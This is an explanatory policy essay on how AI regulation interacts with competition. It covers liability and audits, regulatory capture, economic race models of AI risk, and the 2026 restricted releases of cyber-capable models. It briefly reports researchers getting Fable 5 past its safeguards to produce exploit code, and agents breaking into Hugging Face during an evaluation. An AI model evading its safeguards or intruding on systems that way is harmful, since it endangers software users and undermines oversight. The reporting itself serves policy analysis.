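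The model is useful mainly as a warning that rules triggered only by use, such as the Texas bill on consequential decisions, can shift work from large developers to small software companies, which are often the newcomers. But its main results assume one developer and one software company, so they don't show what happens when several developers compete for customers who care about safety. In the example, customers also pay for every improvement in safety, which isn't true of protection against a pandemic that would mostly kill people who never bought the product. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use audits, liability or something else.

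### Audits or liability

Liability is arguably the duty that best protects newcomers, because its cost grows with a company's reach. A start-up must pay for an audit before it has earned anything, even if its model is harmless. Liability also lets each company find the cheapest way to be safe, whereas an audit can force everyone to follow the same procedures. Laufer and colleagues cite a 1993 model by the economists Viscusi and Moore in which product liability does not necessarily hamper innovation.

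Critics reply that liability comes too late for a catastrophe, and that a lawsuit is a weak threat to a company that couldn't pay the damages. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than fifty deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The average harm is $10 million a year, so removing the risk would be worth up to $10 million a year to the public. But a developer with $50 million in assets can lose no more than $50 million, so its average loss is only $50,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on precautions. A company with $100 billion in assets would face the full average loss of $10 million a year.

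In this example, liability costs the newcomer little, largely because other people bear the risk. If lawmakers required every developer to carry enough insurance to pay for the damage, an insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year on average, and the small company would again pay 20 percent of its $50 million revenue. Insurance would still have one advantage over a flat audit fee, because a developer could lower its premium by making its model safer. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price, and they might refuse to cover the largest losses.

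This seems a decisive objection to relying on liability alone for biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. For harms that a developer can afford to pay for, such as bad financial advice, liability is probably better than an audit. A cheap screening of each model could also show which developers need an audit, which would spare most newcomers from having one.

### Studies of regulatory capture in AI

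Large companies may also influence what the duties say. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that they often promote standards that match their own practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources or different technology will struggle to meet them. They could influence Illinois's audits this way, because the auditor must follow "best practices" that somebody has to write. A standard that specifies a result, such as refusing 99 percent of a set of dangerous requests, gives rivals more freedom than one that specifies the size of a safety team.

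In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map how companies influence AI policy. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, ranging from lobbying and bribery to funding research and exaggerating what a technology can do. They then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

Of the 100 articles, 25 were ones the researchers had shared with each other as relevant to the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories sampled from periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final list.

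The count is good evidence that companies use many different tactics, and the list gives investigators things to look for. But the count is much weaker evidence of how common each tactic is. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories, so how common it appears depends heavily on who picked the articles. Journalists also rarely see private meetings. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure the extent of capture or establish its causes, and that their results don't show whether the tactics changed any regulation.

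Some categories also make it hard to separate capture from ordinary disagreement. One mechanism, "playing victim", covers public complaints about unfair rules, but a company may complain because a rule is unfair. Another covers organising small businesses to oppose a policy, but those businesses may have their own good reasons to object to a fixed cost.

The study barely addresses whether audits and licences would protect the leading developers. The most common arguments it found were that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of articles) and that rules amount to red tape (15 percent). Companies use these arguments to weaken regulation. Stigler predicted instead that an industry would seek rules to keep rivals out, which can also happen but calls for a different remedy.

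Researchers could get better evidence by following one law through its drafts and recording who asked for each change, whether it passed, and which companies already met the new requirement. The amendments to SB 53 would be a good first case. The higher revenue floor does not fit the theory that large developers use regulation to burden start-ups, although a complete record might show that other clauses do.

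## What the number of competitors does to safety

Some economists think that losing small developers, which critics usually count as a drawback of regulation, could make AI safer. They argue that companies racing to build the most powerful model have less reason to be careful, and that the pressure grows as more companies join. If they are right, a rule limiting who may build advanced models could protect the public simply by keeping some developers out.

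### How a race reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the argument. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is assigned at random, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

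In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, the teams' hostility to each other, determines how they value a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a rival's success is worth 0 to them, the same as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is at its maximum, capability ranges from 0 to 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Two teams have each chosen a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Since a win is worth 0.5 on average, this is an expected gain of 0.005. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point if that team wins, which happens half the time, for an expected loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

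With five teams at the same safety level, a team still gains 0.005 from the cut. But each team now wins only one time in five, so it loses just 0.002 from the extra risk. All five keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to 80 percent.

In general, the safety level is μ/(en), where μ is the highest possible capability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take no risks. If five teams face an 80 percent risk, halving their enmity would therefore cut it to 60 percent without reducing the number of teams.

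More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With enmity at 0.5 and capability ranging up to 6, the formulas give a disaster risk of about 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. If capability ranges only up to 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 percent to 72 percent.

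### When firms race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), adds a limit on firms' resources. In its model, firms race to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more goes to speed.

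They find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

The following illustrative numbers use a simpler set-up than the paper's. Firms split an industry's resources equally, and each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed. The chance of catastrophe equals the share of the winner's resources spent on speed. A safe win is worth $100 billion, while a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion.

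| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected prize | Each firm's expected loss | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% | $40 billion | $20 billion | +$20 billion |
| 3 | 25% | $25 billion | $25 billion | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | $14 billion | $29 billion | −$14 billion |

Two firms settle at 20 percent because neither would profit from going further. Another percentage point of speed would improve a firm's odds of winning, a gain worth about $1 billion. It would also add a percentage point of risk in the half of cases where that firm wins. A catastrophe would cost the firm $200 billion, including the lost prize, so the expected cost is also $1 billion. If five firms started at 20 percent, the same step would gain each of them about $0.64 billion and cost $0.4 billion, so they would speed up.

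The critical size here is three. Each of the five firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none gains by leaving, because a firm that left would give up its $14 billion expected prize and still face nearly the whole $29 billion expected loss.

The NBER paper also finds that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses once the number of firms passes the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because developers can spend on both speed and safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an already concentrated market.

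Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that each of four policies can help in some circumstances: consolidation, regulation of resources, ways for a firm to commit itself to caution, and a cautious public project. In their model, when a firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect, even though it would add a competitor. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

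Under this model, AI companies may also ask for regulation because a rule that binds everyone would let them be more careful without falling behind. That motive is selfish, but it doesn't depend on keeping newcomers out.

### What changes with the assumptions

The assumption of a fixed pool of resources is the easiest to doubt, since a new AI company usually raises its own money and buys its own chips. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead gives each lab its own computing power. His model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower helps because safety research progresses in the meantime, and without that progress a delay would only prolong the danger.

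More labs still mean more risk. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model so that three labs would devote half their computing power to capability research. The comparisons between the figures are more informative, though they also depend on his choices. For example, he assumes that adding a lab doesn't by itself change the industry's total risk at a given speed. When he instead has each lab add its own risk, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case he calculates.

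Gan also varies how much it matters to be first. In his main case, a lab with a one-year lead has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning the prize. Halving the effect of timing on who wins lowers the risk with three labs from 75 percent to 49 percent, and removing it lowers the risk to 12 percent. Rules that make it easier for customers to change providers might therefore reduce the risk from racing without removing any competitor, because a better model could still win customers if it arrived late. The effect would be smaller if AI were less dangerous to begin with. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk, the reward for being first accounts for less than half of the extra risk from racing, on average, compared with about two-thirds in his main case.

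Another assumption can reverse the effect of adding competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), by Polborn, who also co-wrote the NBER paper, finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes each one less reckless. In its model, firms choose how loosely to restrict a technology, and a catastrophe occurs if the least restricted version crosses an unknown threshold, whichever firm is winning. A firm that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's therefore faces all of the added risk, however many rivals it has. Its reward for doing so shrinks as rivals are added, because a small improvement is less likely to decide a contest among five firms than one between two.

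The models differ mainly in whether a developer's carelessness matters only if that developer wins. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that it matters only then, which suits a race to a single superintelligence. Polborn assumes that carelessness can matter even if the developer loses, which fits present hazards better. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, the damage did not depend on OpenAI winning a race. But Polborn also assumes that a second firm with equally loose restrictions adds no risk, although a second firm creates another chance of theft or escape.

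Preventing many everyday failures helps a developer compete, because customers avoid an AI agent that deletes their files. The models above instead all make safety compete with speed or power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerably on preventing many types of accident, and that this spending is hard to separate from improving the product. The paper makes an exception for catastrophic risks, which it finds frontier companies neglect. This exception makes sense because a customer gains very little from choosing a chatbot that is less likely to help a stranger cause a pandemic.

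Liability and the ability to withdraw a bad product also change the outcome. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product immediately or test it first. They can withdraw an unsafe product, and they pay for part of the harm it does. If the first to release wins a much larger share of the market, both may release too early. But if their products are similar and testing is unreliable, each firm prefers to let its rival release first and learn from that whether the technology is safe, so competition can produce too few early releases. This second outcome is unlikely for open-weight models, which no one can withdraw.

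Their analysis also shows why full liability isn't always ideal. Suppose there is only one firm, and a safe product gives its customers $2 of benefit for every $1 of profit. The firm releases at the right time if it pays for a third of any harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would be too cautious, because it receives only a third of the benefit. With two firms, setting liability correctly isn't enough to get the timing right, since each can still gain by releasing before the other.

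A developer might ignore liability for a disaster that would destroy it anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a company can't know in advance how bad a failure would be. The same flaw might cause extinction or a smaller accident whose survivors could sue, so the prospect of paying them damages discourages the company from releasing a system that could cause either. This argument works only for a company that could afford those damages.

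Even with the number of firms fixed at two, the outcome can range from an early stop to certain disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that would both like to stop once the danger is high enough. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of capability. But neither may ever stop if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each doubts that its rival would ever do so. The paper quotes the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

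### Evidence from other industries

Nobody can observe the same AI race with two developers and then with five, so the nearest evidence comes from other industries where one company's mistakes hurt outsiders.

In a 1990 article, the economist Michael Keeley argued that deregulation had exposed American banks to more competition and so reduced the value of their charters, or licenses to operate. Banks with less valuable charters had less to lose by failing. They held less capital relative to their assets and paid more to attract large deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them riskier. A profitable AI company would likewise have more to lose from a scandal or a shutdown than one near bankruptcy.

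John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in 2005 that this reasoning overlooks the banks' borrowers. A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans, and businesses that owe more interest have to take bigger risks to repay it. Concentration can therefore make the bank's own loans riskier. Something similar could happen if a dominant AI company raised its prices, because some customers would move to cheap open-weight models with weaker safeguards.

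In the American nuclear industry, market pressure increased while a strong safety regulator stayed in place. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on the wholesale electricity market. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared those reactors with the ones the utilities kept and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires and unplanned power changes and exposed workers to less radiation, even though they produced more electricity.

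Hausman attributes the improvement to the money a plant loses when an accident closes it, which is a great deal when electricity sells for far more than it costs to produce. Regulated utilities felt less pressure because they could usually recover their costs from customers. But the size of the improvement is doubtful. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected problems in the data on unplanned shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. The safest reading is that competition did not make the reactors noticeably more dangerous.

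That result probably depends on the regulator's power to order unsafe plants to close. Hausman warns that it might not hold under weaker rules, and that the data can't measure the risk of a meltdown directly. A government with the power to halt a dangerous AI model similarly gives its developer a commercial reason to be careful, but that reason is much weaker if the developer can keep selling after a serious incident.

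The clearest evidence that competition can harm the public comes from vehicle testing. New York relies on private garages to test most cars' emissions, and these garages also hope to win the driver's repair business. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and those that failed a car were more likely to lose the customer. New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did.

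In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) estimated that an extra competitor within 0.2 miles changed New York's 93 percent pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. They suspected that New York had so many garages that one more hardly mattered. Chile was a better place to test this, because its government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas had only one.

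When a competitor arrived, the existing company passed about 95 percent of older cars on the emissions test, up from 90 percent, so it failed about half as many as before. The change was largest where a monopoly gained its first rival, and further rivals added little. Air pollution near the affected areas rose by about 20 percent. Traffic accidents did not clearly increase, although the same stations also became more lenient about brakes and other safety equipment, possibly because drivers care about their own brakes and repair them anyway, whereas other people breathe most of their exhaust. Similarly, an AI agent that deletes files harms its own user, whereas a model that helps someone make a weapon mostly endangers other people.

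The garages resemble AI auditors more than AI developers. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can switch to another after a bad report, just as a driver can switch garages. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single inspection company, or assigning drivers to stations and charging those who want to switch. A regulator could assign auditors to developers, which would remove much of the temptation to be lenient while still allowing several auditing firms to operate.

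### What AI companies have done under competition

Since 2025, some leading developers have made their safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

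In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the unilateral commitment in the original 2023 policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

This is close to what the race models predict, but it isn't proof. A company may also abandon a promise because it was badly designed or expensive to keep, and cite competition as a respectable excuse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points to a growing number of reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports are better evidence than policy documents because they concern what companies did, but they can't show how thorough the same companies' testing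 would have been without rivals.

Companies have also accepted delays. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, even as Chinese developers continued to publish theirs, and released it in August. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos to selected partners. Companies can evidently exercise some caution despite competition, at least when a delay is short or a company is ahead.

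How much one careful company reduces risk depends on how its rivals respond. In the NBER model, they slow down too. Gan finds that they may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. In his main case, one of three labs almost stops its capability research, and the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would bring if applied to all three.

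The White House accord of September 2026 calls for its six signatories to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. It does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model suggests that such measures would reduce the risk without ending the race. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 percent to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 percent to 54 percent, but the labs would also put more into capability research and so lose part of the benefit.

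### What fewer developers would achieve

Reducing the number of developers lowers risk less than changing what they race for. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75 percent to 53 percent. A common limit on capability research that delayed the final stage by no more than a year would lower it to 47 percent and keep all three labs. With no cap on the delay, the limit that best served the labs' joint interests would lower the risk to 6 percent but nearly eliminate capability research. Gan leaves out what customers would lose from such a long wait, so a government can't use that figure to decide how long a delay to impose.

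A merger or a licensing rule is also harder to reverse than a speed limit, and it covers only the developers within a government's jurisdiction. If the United States went from five leading labs to three, the three would still be racing Chinese developers. The public would lose some of the benefits of domestic competition, and the pressure on labs to hurry might not fall much.

Rules that shape market structure could do more for safety when the danger grows with the number of companies that hold the models, as with theft. The benefit also depends on how well the remaining companies protect their models and how much they let a regulator see, so a monopoly with poor security could be less safe than three careful rivals.

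The models also provide very little basis for deciding which companies should remain. Armstrong and his co-authors give all their teams the same prospects, and Gan's labs are identical, so removing any one of them has the same effect. Neither result favours the current leaders over a newcomer. In Polborn's model, the firms differ, and the one that most wants to win sets the level of risk for everyone. Removing a more cautious competitor would keep that firm in the race and make the outcome worse. If that firm were the market leader, a rule that protected the leader would leave the main source of danger in place.

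A government that wanted fewer developers would therefore need evidence about each one's conduct, such as its security record, its incidents and whether it had kept earlier promises, and a fair way to choose among them. In Chile, companies bid for the concession to run inspections in each area. The government tenders the concession again when it expires, and an operator caught cheating can lose it. An AI licence awarded in this way, on published safety criteria and for a fixed term, would limit the number of developers without guaranteeing any of them a place. Supporters of a lasting lead for particular companies would have to justify its permanence separately.

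## Judging restricted access to a dangerous model

A government or a developer can restrict access to a particular model without limiting the number of developers. The model is then released only to approved users, for a time or indefinitely. As with any rule that shapes developers' market position, supporters have to show that excluding other users reduces harm. In 2026 they argued mainly that restricting access would give defenders a head start against cyberattacks.

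### When a head start works

A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. If maintainers of important software can use it for some months before criminals have anything as good, they can fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

Restricted access can give defenders a head start in fixing software flaws, but only if attackers don't already have an equally capable model. The approved users must look after software that many people rely on, and they must not misuse the model or let someone steal it. The head start must also last longer than it takes to confirm a flaw, fix it and get people to install the fix.

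Suppose attackers will have an equal model in nine months. Confirming a flaw takes six weeks, writing the fix takes two, and most users need three months to install it, so closing a flaw takes about five months. Defenders can close the flaws they find in the first four months, but those they find later will still be open when the attackers catch up. Finding flaws faster in the eighth month would help very little, while installing fixes faster would help a lot.

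### The restrictions of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set no end date but hoped to release similar models widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

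The White House then rejected a plan to give about 70 more companies access. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, officials feared that Anthropic had too little computing power and that more users could limit the government's own access. Limited computing power can be a good reason to take fewer customers, but it has nothing to do with whether those companies would misuse the model.

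On June 2, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a clearer idea of how it chose them. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

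A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. On June 12 the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern.

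The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government had offered no written evidence against it.

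The government reversed the order in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, calling them "trusted partners" in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved partners. Lutnick reserved the right to reassess if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026).

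The criteria remained vague even then. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that Lutnick described the talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could copy Anthropic's new filter but would struggle to work out what alignment with US interests required.

In the same month, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI gave around 20 companies access to the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). According to a leaked memo reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access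 "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI complied but objected to making this arrangement the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied having approved anything and pointed to the June executive order's bar on mandatory licensing. Under that order, companies can voluntarily give the government early access for up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). But the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two products, so OpenAI could hardly have felt free to refuse access.

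By July, the government was reportedly also deciding who could join the companies' own programs. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, needed government approval for their partner lists through a scheme called Gold Eagle. The White House again called participation voluntary. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says trusted-partner status may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and reports confusion about it outside the administration.

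The administration finished a framework for reviewing advanced models on August 1 but did not publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration showed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework.

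Google later chose on its own to restrict Gemini 4 Argon. It first gave access to selected cybersecurity workers through a program called Fairwind and planned to add paying customers after further safety tests, according to Xataka (2026).

| Restriction | Who decided | Known criteria | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, with the White House blocking one expansion | Responsibility for critical software; later also security requirements | No end date |
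| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Nationality, then a list of trusted partners | 18 days of export controls; Mythos 5 stayed with partners afterwards |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, with the government approving customers | None published | 13 days |
| Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists | Reportedly the government, from July | None published | No known end date |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Selected cybersecurity workers | Until it passes more safety tests |

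### What the head start achieved

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. As soon as it plans to report a flaw, it posts a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but changing one word of them would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that it has not altered them.

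The results so far look modest. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, while Anthropic's total of possible flaws had grown by nearly 12,000.

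Anthropic's own count of fixes is higher, with its disclosure dashboard (2026) listing 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because the larger one includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, and only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure better measures what defenders have done, but it still means maintainers have patched only about one in eight reported flaws.

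VulnCheck also seems to misread the growing number of duplicates, about 1,650 by November, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic counts a flaw differently if someone else already knew about it.

The main bottleneck is a shortage of people to fix the flaws. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Some reports are also not worth their time. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic not to be vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. If all 629 patches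 came in the seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers fixed about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, they would need about four years to clear the rest, far longer than any head start Anthropic expected, although many of the reports are recent and some will prove to be false alarms.

However, the ledger leaves out a large part of the benefit because it does not cover the flaws that Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own software. Anthropic reported in May that partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than the ledger lists as fixed in total. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' figures, and the partners have not necessarily fixed every flaw they found.

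The ledger also does not measure how many attacks the restriction prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would also lead to few attacks, so this figure is weak evidence for either side.

Even a complete count of fixes measures only the benefit of giving defenders the model, not the benefit of withholding it from everyone else. Suppose defenders fix 600 flaws during a restriction, and attackers with the same model would have exploited 30 of them first. The restriction prevented those 30 attacks, but defenders would have fixed the other 570 flaws without it. If companies outside the program would have used the model to fix 50 dangerous flaws of their own, the restriction also left those open.

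Leaving companies out may mean losing substantial security gains. According to Anthropic's May update, customers had used Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier, and companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can fix open-source software. Still, the comparison suggests that giving many users a good model can sometimes improve security more than giving a few users the best one.

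### The antitrust objection

Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that Glasswing risks breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. She is concerned that members share technical information and best practices privately, since the Justice Department has said that exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price. She also argues that the arrangement might amount to a group boycott of everyone outside it. Google could secure its products before smaller rivals could, and CrowdStrike got a tool that smaller security firms did not. If Anthropic later released the model to everyone, the firms it had left out would be the easiest targets.

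Singh also doubts that the danger justified so much exclusion. OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, and the large-scale harms it feared never happened. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence of danger, but by November 2026 there was much more of it than there had been for GPT-2, including the British tests in which later models took over a hardened network.

The boycott charge seems weaker than the one about information. A boycott requires an agreement to keep others out, but Anthropic appears to have chosen the members itself, and American law usually lets a company choose its customers. Her example of browsers is also less troubling than it first seems, because Mozilla competes with Google's Chrome and had the model too. It would be odd to delay a fix that protects Chrome's users until every rival could make the same one. But none of this helps a small software company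 that wasn't invited.

Her modest remedy is for companies to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating its view of a planned collaboration. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several of these to companies supplying protective equipment and medicines. For a program like Glasswing, such a review could limit how long access stays exclusive, restrict the shared information to security, and stop members from using the model to improve their commercial products. It would make a later lawsuit less likely, though it would not protect the companies from one. Companies that sincerely want a temporary defensive program would lose very little by asking for a review.

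### Secret criteria and independent scrutiny

Singh's objection concerns agreements between companies, but much of the power over access has since moved to the government. Stan reports that the coalition complained that keeping the review framework secret entrenches the biggest labs. A developer that has seen the framework can design its tests and safeguards to pass, while a start-up has to guess and may lose months if it guesses wrong. Dean Ball described the same problem for customers when he complained that nobody knew how to qualify for access to GPT-5.6.

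A government should not publish the exact prompts it uses to test whether a model will help with cyberattacks, since developers could train models to refuse only those. This is a reason to keep the prompts secret, but not the standard a model must meet, who may apply or how long a decision takes.

Another reply is that the delays have been short. The commentator thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, calls the policy terrible but points out that it slows releases, not development, and that a developer needs the first few weeks for other preparations anyway. He would worry more if delays often stretched to months. This is a good answer to the fear that approvals will cripple American AI, but a customer left off the access list may still have to compete throughout the delay against a company with the better model.

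Restricted access also makes a developer's statements harder to check. Xataka observes that Google published Argon's results and that independent verification was scarce because so few people could use the model. AISI, the US government and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable before its release, which is probably better scrutiny than most models receive. But a developer that picks its own testers can avoid the most hostile ones. VulnCheck could criticise Glasswing in detail only because Anthropic had published the ledger, which no law required it to do.

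### Cutting off a rival

Restricting a dangerous model also differs from refusing to supply a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said publicly that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

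Nobody suggested that Windsurf's customers would use Claude for cyberattacks, and Anthropic continued selling the same models to other coding companies. Windsurf could not have kept its access by adding safeguards, because Anthropic objected to its expected owner. A company may be entitled to cut off access for that reason, and competition law is the right way to judge the decision. But the decision is not a safety measure, and a law on restricted access should not protect it as one.

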